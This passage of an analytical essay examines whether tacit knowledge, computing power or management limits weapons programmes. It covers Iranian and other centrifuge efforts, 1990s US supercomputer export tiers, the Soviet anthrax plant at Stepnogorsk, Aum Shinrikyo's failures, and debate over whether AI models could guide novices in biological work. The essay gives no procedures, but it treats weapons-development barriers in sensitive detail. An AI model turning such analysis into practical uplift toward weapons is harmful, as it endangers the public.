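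Iran also shows how a programme can make up for missing know-how on its own. Its engineers had the materials and specifications for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the failures to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. Carrigan rightly presents this as an example of the importance of tacit knowledge. But she also estimates that Iran lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work to the mistake, a setback that a government can easily absorb.

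Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". Governments that want to prevent a new nuclear state usually try to cut off materials and equipment, but Dennis concludes that they could also try to interrupt the learning, and use the time gained for diplomacy or economic pressure. This would help only if they had a plausible plan for that time. Dennis accepts that a determined state with money and a civilian nuclear programme is difficult to stop, and gives North Korea as the example.

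Some tacit knowledge is communal, and Sims (2007) sees it as something groups produce in their exchanges with one another. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a routine that fits this view. When a weapon part left the factory floor with a small scratch, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where designers decided whether it mattered. The answer drew on both the people who made the part and those who understood its purpose. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

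### Small enrichment teams and bad managers

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, presents the strongest evidence that skill is no longer much of a barrier for states. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and previously secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. A passage from his article in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) contrasts the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed about 12,000 people, with later centrifuge plants that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build.

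This challenges the idea that technology controls can prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. MIT News' *Rethinking nuclear security efforts* summarises the finding that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Kemp suggests that governments may instead have to focus on why states want nuclear weapons.

A small team that builds a working centrifuge without foreign help still needs tacit knowledge, which it acquires by practice, much as Iran's engineers did. But this learning may be fairly easy, which is a more serious problem for the tacit-knowledge thesis. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why re-creating lost skill should be easier than creating it the first time. Kemp's history suggests that a modest national effort is enough, at least for basic centrifuges. His evidence concerns producing the material, though, and turning it into a weapon could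 be harder or easier.

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) counts at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 as definite failures, and finds that most of the successful ones took far longer than expected. In an interview with Keck (*Jacques E. C. Hymans*, 2012), Hymans called it striking that so many states still struggled with a technology from the 1940s. He blames poor management by rulers in many developing countries, who interfere with their scientists and undermine their professionalism, and so obstruct the weapons programmes they ordered.

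A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes two of his cases. Yugoslavia began a nuclear energy programme in the 1940s, but poor organisation and the departure of scientists to the West weakened it. Tito later ordered generals to produce a bomb, but they never did. In China, Mao gave the work high priority, and Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser, was free to run it properly. The review says China succeeded in about five years, while the table above gives nine. The two counts presumably start at different points, so the durations depend heavily on the choice of starting date.

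Hymans's argument and the tacit-knowledge thesis overlap more than they conflict. When scientists leave a badly run programme, they take their skills with them, and those who remain have fewer people to learn from. Iraq appears in both literatures, as a country short of skilled staff and as one of Hymans's cases of how rulers affect their scientists' work. But Hymans's argument can help explain why some programmes failed when a simple shortage of know-how cannot, because the early programmes, apart from Britain's, all succeeded despite starting without people who had built a bomb. The difference must have been something that affected how well programmes learned, and management is a good candidate.

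So the evidence supports only a narrower version of the thesis, roughly Dennis's claim that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a state down. Whether the state eventually succeeds depends more on its access to material, how it manages its scientists and how long it keeps trying.

### Why small groups are different

This conclusion does not extend to terrorist groups or individuals, who have far less room to learn from failure. A two-year delay that would only inconvenience a government may end the project for people hiding from the police. Even Kemp's few dozen technicians work for a national programme, with a legal workplace and support from the country's industry and universities.

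Comparison with state programmes can also overstate the difficulty for a group that wants a single crude device. In every well-documented programme after 1945, the state treated its first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal, so it needed reliability and an understanding of the results. A group that wanted only one device might accept a much lower standard. It would also be relying on material that someone else had produced, so the difficulty of producing that material, which dominated most state programmes' budgets, would be a poor guide to its chances.

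In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that people who had obtained fissile material could build a crude weapon with readily available equipment. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. It concluded that a terrorist group with the material could still succeed, but only if specialists from several distinct fields took part directly, and that even people with practical experience could expect substantial problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried.

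## Export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States tried to keep computers, among other goods, out of foreign weapons programmes. Export limits would probably have done little to stop a newcomer like Iraq, which had plenty of computing power but too few designers. But the limits also covered Russia and China, where faster machines were more useful because the weapons laboratories had experienced staff and their own test results. For about a decade, American officials had to set a numerical limit on computing power and repeatedly had to raise it.

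During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted sales of nearly all computers to communist countries. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, judge that the policy worked very well for the fastest machines, with few known cases of a hostile country covertly acquiring and using one. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes this to the large size of early supercomputers, the small number built, and buyers' need for prolonged support from the seller. Personal computers had none of these features, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first wave of them. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer sales, at first by keeping a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold.

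### MTOPS and the country tiers

The threshold was a rating in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Goodman and colleagues treat one MTOPS as roughly equal to a million FLOP per second. The formula combined a computer's speeds at different kinds of operation and adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled. The rating was theoretical because it came from the hardware's design, not from timing a real program. This let officials rate a desktop and a supercomputer on the same scale, but the rating was a poor guide to how fast a machine would run any particular program.

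The first threshold, 195 MTOPS, soon covered machines that were not generally considered supercomputers. On an early visit to Silicon Valley, President Clinton stopped at Silicon Graphics, where an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS but agreed with Japan on 1,500.

From January 1996 the limit depended on the destination:

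- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Exporters needed no licence.
- Tier 2 included South America, much of South-East Asia and South Africa. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilians.
- Tier 4 included Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, to which the government allowed almost no sales.

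The table shows how the limits, measured in MTOPS, rose. It relies mainly on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history from the Congressional Research Service. Dates from 1999 onwards are those of the announcements, and some changes took effect up to six months later.

| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
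| 1992 | 195 (before tiers) | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (before tiers) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Merged with tier 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Merged with tier 1 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for China and Russia therefore rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The gaming card in the earlier estimate of wartime arithmetic would rate tens of millions of MTOPS, more than a hundred times the highest figure in the table.

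### The Stanford test

The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the study by Goodman and colleagues to find out whether the controls still made sense. The team, based at Stanford University, reduced the policy to three premises. The controls have a purpose only if some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, and some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. They can work only if the computers have features that make control possible.

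These premises lead to a test with numbers. Let U be the rating of the most powerful computer that countries of concern can get whatever the government does, either because they make it themselves or because it is too widely sold to control. Let aᵢ be the lowest rating at which someone could usefully carry out application i. A limit T is worth having only if some important application has aᵢ greater than U, and the cautious place to put it is:

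U ≤ T ≤ the smallest aᵢ above U

Let T be the performance level above which exports are controlled, and U the highest level that the government can't keep from buyers. If T is below U, the controls cover some sales that the government can't stop. Let aᵢ be the minimum performance that application i needs. If T is above the smallest aᵢ, buyers can freely get enough computing power for that application.

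To estimate U, the team considered how large each kind of machine was, how many the manufacturers made, how many firms and dealers sold it, and how easily an owner could add processors. For mid-1995 they put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above that they found a group of research and development applications starting at about 7,000, and a group of military operations starting at about 10,000. The second group included battlefield surveillance and defending ships against missiles. Taking the higher estimate of U, the test for 1995 gives:

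5,000 ≤ T ≤ 7,000

A control was therefore worth having in 1995, but not for long. The team expected U to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. A control could then no longer cover the start of the research group, and a limit would have to fall between 7,500 and 10,000. They expected U to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. After that, neither starting point would justify a limit, and any control would have to protect a more demanding application.

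The minimum computing power needed for a problem of fixed size also tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Once freely available computers are powerful enough to solve such a problem, they remain so. For example, McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that the designers of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, which was well below U by 1995. Goodman and colleagues point out that a computer able to design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that can't manufacture the aircraft.

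The limits of January 1996 only partly met the test. The civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of the range for 1995, but the military limit of 2,000 was well below U. Goodman and colleagues accept that controls can be useful simply by making an adversary spend more time and money, much as Dennis argues about tacit knowledge. But they add that this extra burden shrinks quickly below U.

The team had only about three months and found the data on applications inadequate. It estimated the values of aᵢ largely by asking American practitioners for the smallest machine they could manage with. People used to fast computers may well have overestimated, which would make the range look wider than it was. A 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concludes that the controls were still viable but much weaker. Important applications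 were easy to find, but few clearly satisfied all three premises.

### What officials said about need

In 1991 the White House press secretary called supercomputers a strategic concern, "particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles". Senator John Glenn had warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding a device. According to Johnston, supporters of strict controls feared that governments such as Iraq's would use fast computers to design and test weapons without physical tests.

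Later statements were more careful. In May 1999, a House of Representatives committee on technology transfers to China, chaired by Christopher Cox, released the public version of its report. The Cox Report described high-performance computers as "not necessary to design nuclear warheads", but useful for that work from about 2,000 MTOPS upwards. McLoughlin and Fergusson likewise report that many experts thought that ordinary commercial computers were enough to design a nuclear weapon, but that successive, more sophisticated generations required more advanced machines.

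Saying that computing power is useful to a programme is a much weaker claim than saying that it limits the programme, because a faster computer adds much to the chance of success only if the programme is already strong at everything else.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also asked Livermore, the weapons laboratory, about the implications of lifting controls on sales to tier 3 countries of computers rated between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000) dealt separately with the two sides of the Stanford test: the performance that weapons-design software needed, and whether anyone could control the hardware, from desktop PCs to the largest supercomputers.

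The government as a whole was less systematic. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told the same committee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that officials had never clearly stated how countries of concern could benefit from computers at each level. In his report on the 1999 limits, the president accepted that buyers could use the newly freed machines for advanced aircraft design, radar and submarine detection, and that these uses would have justified controls if the machines had been less widely available. Johnson could not check this reasoning, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

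### American computers in Sarov and Changsha

The public learned in 1997 that American computers had reached weapons institutes in Russia and China. One was Arzamas-16, in the Russian city now called Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. After the United States refused several requests to export computers for nuclear-related work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules and installed them at the institute. The United States at first demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed instead to move them to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in Sarov in October 1999.

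In the Chinese case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer to an institute in Changsha without a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research facility run by the Chinese military. The computer went back to the United States that November.

Congress responded the same month by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. American officials also had to check where each machine had gone after the sale. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind, although some of the uninspected computers were no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

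Both buyers belonged to established nuclear powers, so these cases show that experienced weapons institutes wanted faster computers, but not that a lack of computers was holding back any country without nuclear weapons.

Illegal sales were also few compared with legal ones. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* reports that between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to China, Russia and other sensitive destinations, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence, which officials required when they suspected a link to military or weapons work.

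### Clusters and the consumer market

Licensing rules applied to whole computers, but buyers could also get computing power in parts. In early 2000, American firms could ship processors rated at up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, along with most of the other components of a machine with eight processors. If the ratings simply add up, that machine would reach:

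8 × 3,500 = 28,000 MTOPS

The limit for a complete computer sold to the same buyer was 20,000.

A buyer could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster to work on different parts of one problem at the same time. The Cox committee found that Chinese users were doing this with less powerful machines. In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* criticised the official justification for that year's higher limits because it covered only individual computers, although other countries could already acquire clusters that exceeded the new thresholds.

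A cluster can run slower than its rating suggests, because some work has to happen in sequence. If 5 percent of a program can't be split up, 100 computers run it only about 17 times as fast as one, even if passing data between them takes no time. Clusters suited some problems much better than others. Johnson also noted that software for running a cluster was easy to find on the internet, but that even a powerful computer couldn't solve a problem without the right application software. For nuclear weapons, that software is the codes whose results the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had learned to distrust.

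Officials eventually set limits by forecasting the computer market. They based the 1999 limit for military buyers on the machines with four and eight Intel Pentium processors that they expected to be on sale in July 2000. The 190,000 MTOPS limit was reportedly a response to Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 Itaniums had exactly that rating. The Federal Register (2000), where the government publishes its rules, similarly justified the 28,000 MTOPS limit as "a realistic and enforceable control level" given what was already on sale.

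By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Even the slowest of these had three times the computing power at which exports to a Chinese military buyer required a licence in early 1999, and many would have needed one for a civilian buyer too.

The computer industry often argued that foreign competitors would make any sale that American firms had to refuse. The evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that mass production made computers hard to control. Johnson found that most of the overseas supply came from American companies and their subsidiaries, which had to obey American rules. The government still had legal control over much of the trade, but it could not track millions of small machines.

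### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

Computing power most clearly limited a nuclear programme after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons but still had to know whether its existing ones worked. Until then, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A New Day Dawns in Supercomputing* (2000), the weapons laboratories had always replaced old weapons with new designs before their retirement dates, and had used underground tests to confirm that the arsenal worked. Without those tests, they had to rely on non-nuclear experiments, records of past tests and simulation.

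The old codes were not enough because they could not predict a weapon's behaviour from physics alone. Designers had adjusted them until they matched test results, which made them reliable for weapons close to the ones tested. But materials age, factories change their methods and some of the original ingredients are no longer made. Each change moves a weapon further from the tested design. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that the adjusted codes may then be invalid, and that without new tests the laboratories need simulations that represent the physics in much finer detail, which takes far more computation.

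An exascale computer does about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly five million times the export limit of 2002. The National Academies' committee discusses machines of this class and thinks the laboratories will need still more computing power. The committee drew partly on briefings from those laboratories, which have an interest in larger computers, but it is hard to dispute its reason, that the other sources of evidence become more valuable when a country rules one out. More computing power cannot completely replace the missing source, so the laboratories also need experiments and old test data. The moratorium of 1958 showed how easily staff can come to trust codes that nobody is checking.

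On this use of computers, the American limits may have been too low to match the real concern. The Cox Report said that the complete three-dimensional models needed to maintain an arsenal without tests required a million MTOPS or more. China had agreed to stop testing, so it had the same problem as the United States. Using the Stanford forecast for the end of the decade, the test for this application gives:

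16,000 ≤ T ≤ 1,000,000

A limit near the top of that range would have interfered with far fewer ordinary sales. Johnson similarly said that a proper analysis might find the real concerns above the existing limits. But the benefit would have been temporary, because U would have passed a million MTOPS in about 2004 if it had kept pace with the limits in the table.

A state building its first bomb has no test results to use in adjusting its codes. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that simulating a nuclear explosion depends on data and codes obtained partly from real tests, and that the few countries with such data keep them secret. This answers much of Glenn's worry about countries testing weapons only on a computer. A newcomer could run a simulation but would have little reason to trust the result. If it stole the data and codes, more computing power would be more useful to it. The Cox committee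 worried about this with China, which it believed had stolen American designs.

A newcomer can also settle for designs as crude as those of the first bombs. Even the lowest limit in the table, 195 MTOPS, allowed a computer nearly 300 million times faster than the four punched-card multipliers at Los Alamos combined.

### How the controls changed, and how AI chips differ

In January 2001, shortly before leaving office, Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard for them remained, but he kept them because the 1997 law required it. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law, although by then the Bush administration had lifted controls on exporting ordinary processors to civilian buyers in most countries.

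Analysts disagreed about what should replace MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought no hardware measure would work and wanted the controls abolished. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered controls on software more reliable. Software controls would have moved the restriction from computing power towards the knowledge built into programs. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting countries, chose a new hardware measure. It counts additions and multiplications on long numbers, in trillions per second, so it was better suited to the largest machines.

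Today's AI chips have some of the features that Goodman and colleagues thought made a computer controllable, including the small number of manufacturers that Sastry and colleagues point to. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips working together, and a purchase that large is much easier to notice than a purchase of eight Pentiums. But because the chips are designed to be linked, a limit on the power of each chip has the same weakness that a limit on each computer had in 2000.

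Demand for computing has also changed. Designing the F-22 took a fixed amount of computing, which commercially available machines could soon provide, whereas leading AI developers have kept enlarging their training runs. Chip controls can therefore constrain developers trying to match the leaders for longer than the 1990s controls constrained aircraft designers. They do less to stop someone who wants only the capabilities of last year's models, because those become easier to reproduce as hardware and methods improve.

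## Skill and organisation in the Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo biological programmes

Nuclear controls can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, but biological weapons require no comparable material that is so easy to single out. Universities and drug companies use much of the same equipment and many of the same organisms as weapons programmes for ordinary work. By the mid-1980s American intelligence agencies were describing biological weapons as easy to make, and officials of both parties have repeated the claim since.

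Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, thinks officials reached this conclusion by applying a nuclear model to biological weapons, where it doesn't fit. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she drew on interviews that she and a colleague held with people from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she argues that when materials are easy to get, knowledge becomes the main barrier. That knowledge is hard to acquire because living organisms change and react to how people handle them, and experience with one organism helps little with the next.

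By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union have succeeded in developing biological weapons, and their success was limited. She puts the cost of the American programme at about $700 million over 27 years and that of the Soviet programme at an estimated $35 billion over 60 years. American veterans told her that they needed about two decades to understand their organisms well enough to use them as weapons. When the Soviet Union founded the Vector institute in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. They still spent five years learning weapons work from teachers from an older weapons institute.

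These figures partly reflect armies' need for weapons they can store, transport and rely on. As with nuclear weapons, a group planning a single attack might settle for much less.

### Protocols and samples at Stepnogorsk

A protocol is a set of written instructions for a laboratory procedure. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains why a good protocol is not enough to carry out the procedure. The people who write protocols leave out their tacit knowledge, often without realising it. They also write for their own site, so users elsewhere have to adapt the instructions to different materials, equipment and staff. And a protocol usually covers one stage, while a weapon requires several. Each stage has its own specialists and can spoil the previous stage's work in its own ways.

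Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce it. The plant had extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them and filled the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the protocol to the plant still took another three years of experiments. By her estimate, the plant took five years to reach production, and its weapon differed from the original. Soviet smallpox production also depended on visits from the weapon's designers.

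Stepnogorsk had the backing of a superpower, the documents and the samples, so the main thing it lacked was probably something the visitors brought with them. Secrecy may have made the shortage worse. According to her book, Soviet authorities deliberately kept parts of the programme separate so that nobody would know too much, and this caused many problems when work moved from the laboratory to production. Some of the delay may therefore have come from security rules that kept people from talking to one another, much as secrecy seems to have slowed the punched-card operators at Los Alamos.

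The Soviet work was delayed but eventually succeeded, because the state could wait and could bring in the only people who already knew how to do it. A group without access to such people might never have finished.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. One Russian first replied that it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of more skills and people the group would need. By the end he had decided it was not so simple, and American scientists changed their minds in the same way. Their revised answers are probably better, but the method biases people towards seeing difficulty, because almost any task sounds harder after someone has listed everything it involves.

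### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo and became an apocalyptic religious group with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. After the group lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to acquire biological weapons. Over the next few years they tried to make and release botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without harming anyone. The group also worked on chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

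Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asks why Aum's biological effort failed despite its impressive resources and dedicated personnel. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates in a book that Aum spent six years and about $10 million on it. The fullest account of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), for which Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed former members, including some on death row.

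Aum's biologists had scientific training, but it did not fit the task. Seiichi Endo, who led the programme, had studied viruses as a postgraduate, while both of Aum's main projects depended on bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the study's launch that bacterial work requires a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and calls the programme's staff novices. That seems too strong for Endo, although it fits her point that expertise in one branch of biology transfers badly to another.

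Aum's chemical programme had the same leader, secrecy and source of money as its biological programme, so these conditions cannot by themselves explain why only the chemical programme killed people. A better match between training and task may be part of the explanation, since one of the chemical programme's main figures had a master's degree in chemistry. Danzig and colleagues call the reasons complex, but they think chemical weapons are probably more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Even so, they conclude that Aum produced sarin only on a laboratory scale and never got its planned factory to work.

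### Skill, secrecy, management and luck

Aum's leaders did most of the weapons work themselves. This made the secret easier to keep, but Danzig and colleagues point out that it greatly reduced the range of skills the programmes could use. Members also did many jobs that outsiders could have done more efficiently.

Fear of the police also delayed the group's work. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons facility on the land. The group took the arrests to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it did not resume serious work on biological weapons until 1992. Danzig's team considers the police investigation of Aum remarkably lax, but finds that even occasional or merely expected police action held the programmes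 back considerably.

Aum's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund the programmes, but left decisions to people badly placed to make them. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, harsh punishment for failure also led members to report fake results.

Bad management is often hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. Bleek writes that mice exposed to one of Aum's products showed no toxic effects, and that the group released it anyway. Perhaps nobody wanted to give Asahara bad news. But Danzig and colleagues report that some of the mice died, which left the member who ran the tests unsure what the results meant. An experienced scientist would have been better able to work that out.

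Bad luck was probably the least important reason that Aum's biological attacks failed. Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation is that the group never had a harmful organism. If so, better weather would not have helped, though members blamed the wind, among other things. Aum would then have failed at the first stage, before most of the difficulties that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes could arise, which is a problem for the view that materials are no barrier in biology. She could reply that obtaining the right organism, and recognising the wrong one, also takes skill.

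Bleek calls the failure "over determined". He expects that if Aum had solved its first problem, it would have struggled with the next, and then with the one after that. Like the individual in the earlier ten-stage example, Aum would have gained almost nothing from perfect help at one stage. The case is therefore good evidence that lack of skill was one serious obstacle, but it cannot show that skill was the binding constraint.

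Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, attributes Aum's failure about equally to bungling and to the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that future groups may be less inept. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secrecy leads to such bungling, because a covert programme has to choose people it can trust, and they are often not the most competent. In the Hear This Idea interview she says that Iraq replaced capable scientists with loyal ones, and that a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme. If she is right, poor management is a fairly dependable obstacle to covert programmes, but not a certain one. Wartime Los Alamos was secret and well run, although a government protected it.

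The evidence about Aum also has weaknesses. Interviews in the detention centre lasted an hour at most, and the authorities did not allow recordings. The head of the biological programme did not talk to the researchers, so their account of the biological work depends heavily on other members' memories.

Danzig and colleagues do not find Aum's failures reassuring, because its success with sarin also followed repeated failures. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Fox News' *Study*, is that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The figure for biologists is hard to reconcile with five years at Stepnogorsk or with Aum's record. It may apply to someone already skilled who wants something much cruder than a military weapon, but then most of the difficulty lies in acquiring the skill.

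### The case that skill can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey think that analysts put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb, as well as past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses. From these examples they draw the elements of success that they think a language model can describe. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

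The Norwegian case shows that a determined person working outside a professional laboratory can do hard technical work. It is weaker evidence about biology, because the work was chemistry, where Danzig also thinks a recipe helps a great deal. The bomber, Anders Behring Breivik, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained one. His case was also chosen because he succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to appear in the literature, so one success is little evidence of how often determination is enough.

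Written records of laboratory work bear more directly on biology. If scientists can describe a procedure fully enough for strangers to repeat it, then the skill they lacked can be put into words, and a model trained on many such descriptions might supply it on request.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a beginner cannot judge AI-generated instructions, and cites experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors. A beginner whose experiment fails may not know whether the instructions, the materials or their own technique was at fault, and each problem calls for a different remedy. Even correct instructions would not give anyone laboratory skills. Experts could make better use of the advice but would still have to test it in the laboratory.

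The part of this reply about errors should weaken as models make fewer of them, but the part about practice should not. She also accuses her opponents of defining tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that people could write down if they took the trouble. Under that definition, a model can supply tacit knowledge almost automatically.

### Unwritten and unwritable

The disagreement is about how much of the missing skill is merely unwritten and how much cannot be written down. In the Hear This Idea interview, she gives an example from physics that involves some of each. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements on sapphire that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed how they did it. The measurement required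 a greased thread, and the Soviets had used oil from their own skin where Western scientists used animal grease.

That trick can be explained in one sentence, so this part of the knowledge had simply not been written down. But after the demonstration the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to get the same results. The visit also proved that the measurements were possible, which gave them a reason to keep trying.

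Another of her examples is a researcher from Belgium who spent about a year at a laboratory in New York learning one biological technique. He could do it there by the end, but when he went home he couldn't reproduce his own results, perhaps because some local material was different. He had already been shown the technique in person and practised it, so a better manual or a longer apprenticeship in New York might not have helped. He lacked a fact about his own laboratory that nobody had discovered, though it could have been written down once discovered.

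Better technology can reduce the need for skill that can't be written down, though people disagree about how much. Dennis gave the example of PCR, in which machines took over much of the technicians' work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites a former student's research, which found that the machines automate only one part of the process and that people still have to solve the problems that arise. Both accounts can be true, because a machine can make a technique far more common and still leave beginners stuck when something goes wrong.

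She also doubts that a machine could tell whether cells look healthy, which experienced biologists judge by eye and find hard to explain. This seems to be one of the weaker parts of her case. Image-recognition programs learn from labelled pictures, so they may still learn a skill that people can't describe, provided that experts supply enough examples. Skills that depend on touch and movement are harder to teach this way.

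The Stepnogorsk case does not settle the matter, because the published account does not distinguish what the visiting scientists told the staff from what they had to show them. A good adviser at a distance might have done nearly as well if the visitors mainly answered questions, but advice would have helped much less if they mainly corrected people's technique at the bench. The three years of adaptation are better evidence for her view, since the staff still had to experiment even with the experts available. Trials that give beginners AI help and measure what they achieve are a more direct test.

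### What the rarity of attacks can show

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that in the years after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. No biological attack of that kind followed. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that their sender worked at a US Army laboratory, which would mean he already had the skill and the material.

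Like the small number of nuclear states, this record is weak evidence of difficulty, because very few groups have tried. When Rosenau wrote in 2001, shortly before the letters, Aum was the only group known to have attempted to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then:

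(1 − p)ⁿ

A common statistical convention is to reject a value of p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, only if it would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. With one failed attempt, this rules out only values of p above 95 percent. Two failures lower the limit to about 78 percent, and ten lower it to about 26 percent. Aum attacked many times, but the same people were repeating the same mistakes, so those attacks don't count as many independent attempts. How Aum failed is therefore much more informative than the fact that it did.

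Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals, gives reasons other than difficulty why so few groups have attempted biological attacks. An attacker cannot aim a contagious disease or control its timing, and protecting one's own side could reveal the plan. For almost any practical purpose, a bomb or a gun works better. These reasons probably explain why most violent groups have not tried, but they don't apply as well to a group like Aum, which wanted to bring about the end of the world and would have had less reason to care about control.

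Difficulty also affects how many people try. Bleek reports that Asahara eventually decided American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If others don't try because they expect to fail, a tool that made success more likely could also increase the number of attempts, and the past rate of attacks would be a poor guide to the future rate.

The groups that try to build biological weapons are not a random sample, because the taboo against these weapons keeps most capable scientists away. That leaves cults and dictatorships, which tend to be badly managed. Their failures are weak evidence of what a competent team could do, and are reassuring only while competent people stay away.

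Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse a viral genome. One put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000 and thought that including private companies could double or triple it. The other estimated 40 to 70 people. They disagreed mainly about how difficult a single laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice the work. Even by the lower estimate, dozens of people have the necessary skills, so something else must explain why they have not misused them.

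## Trials of whether AI help replaces laboratory skill

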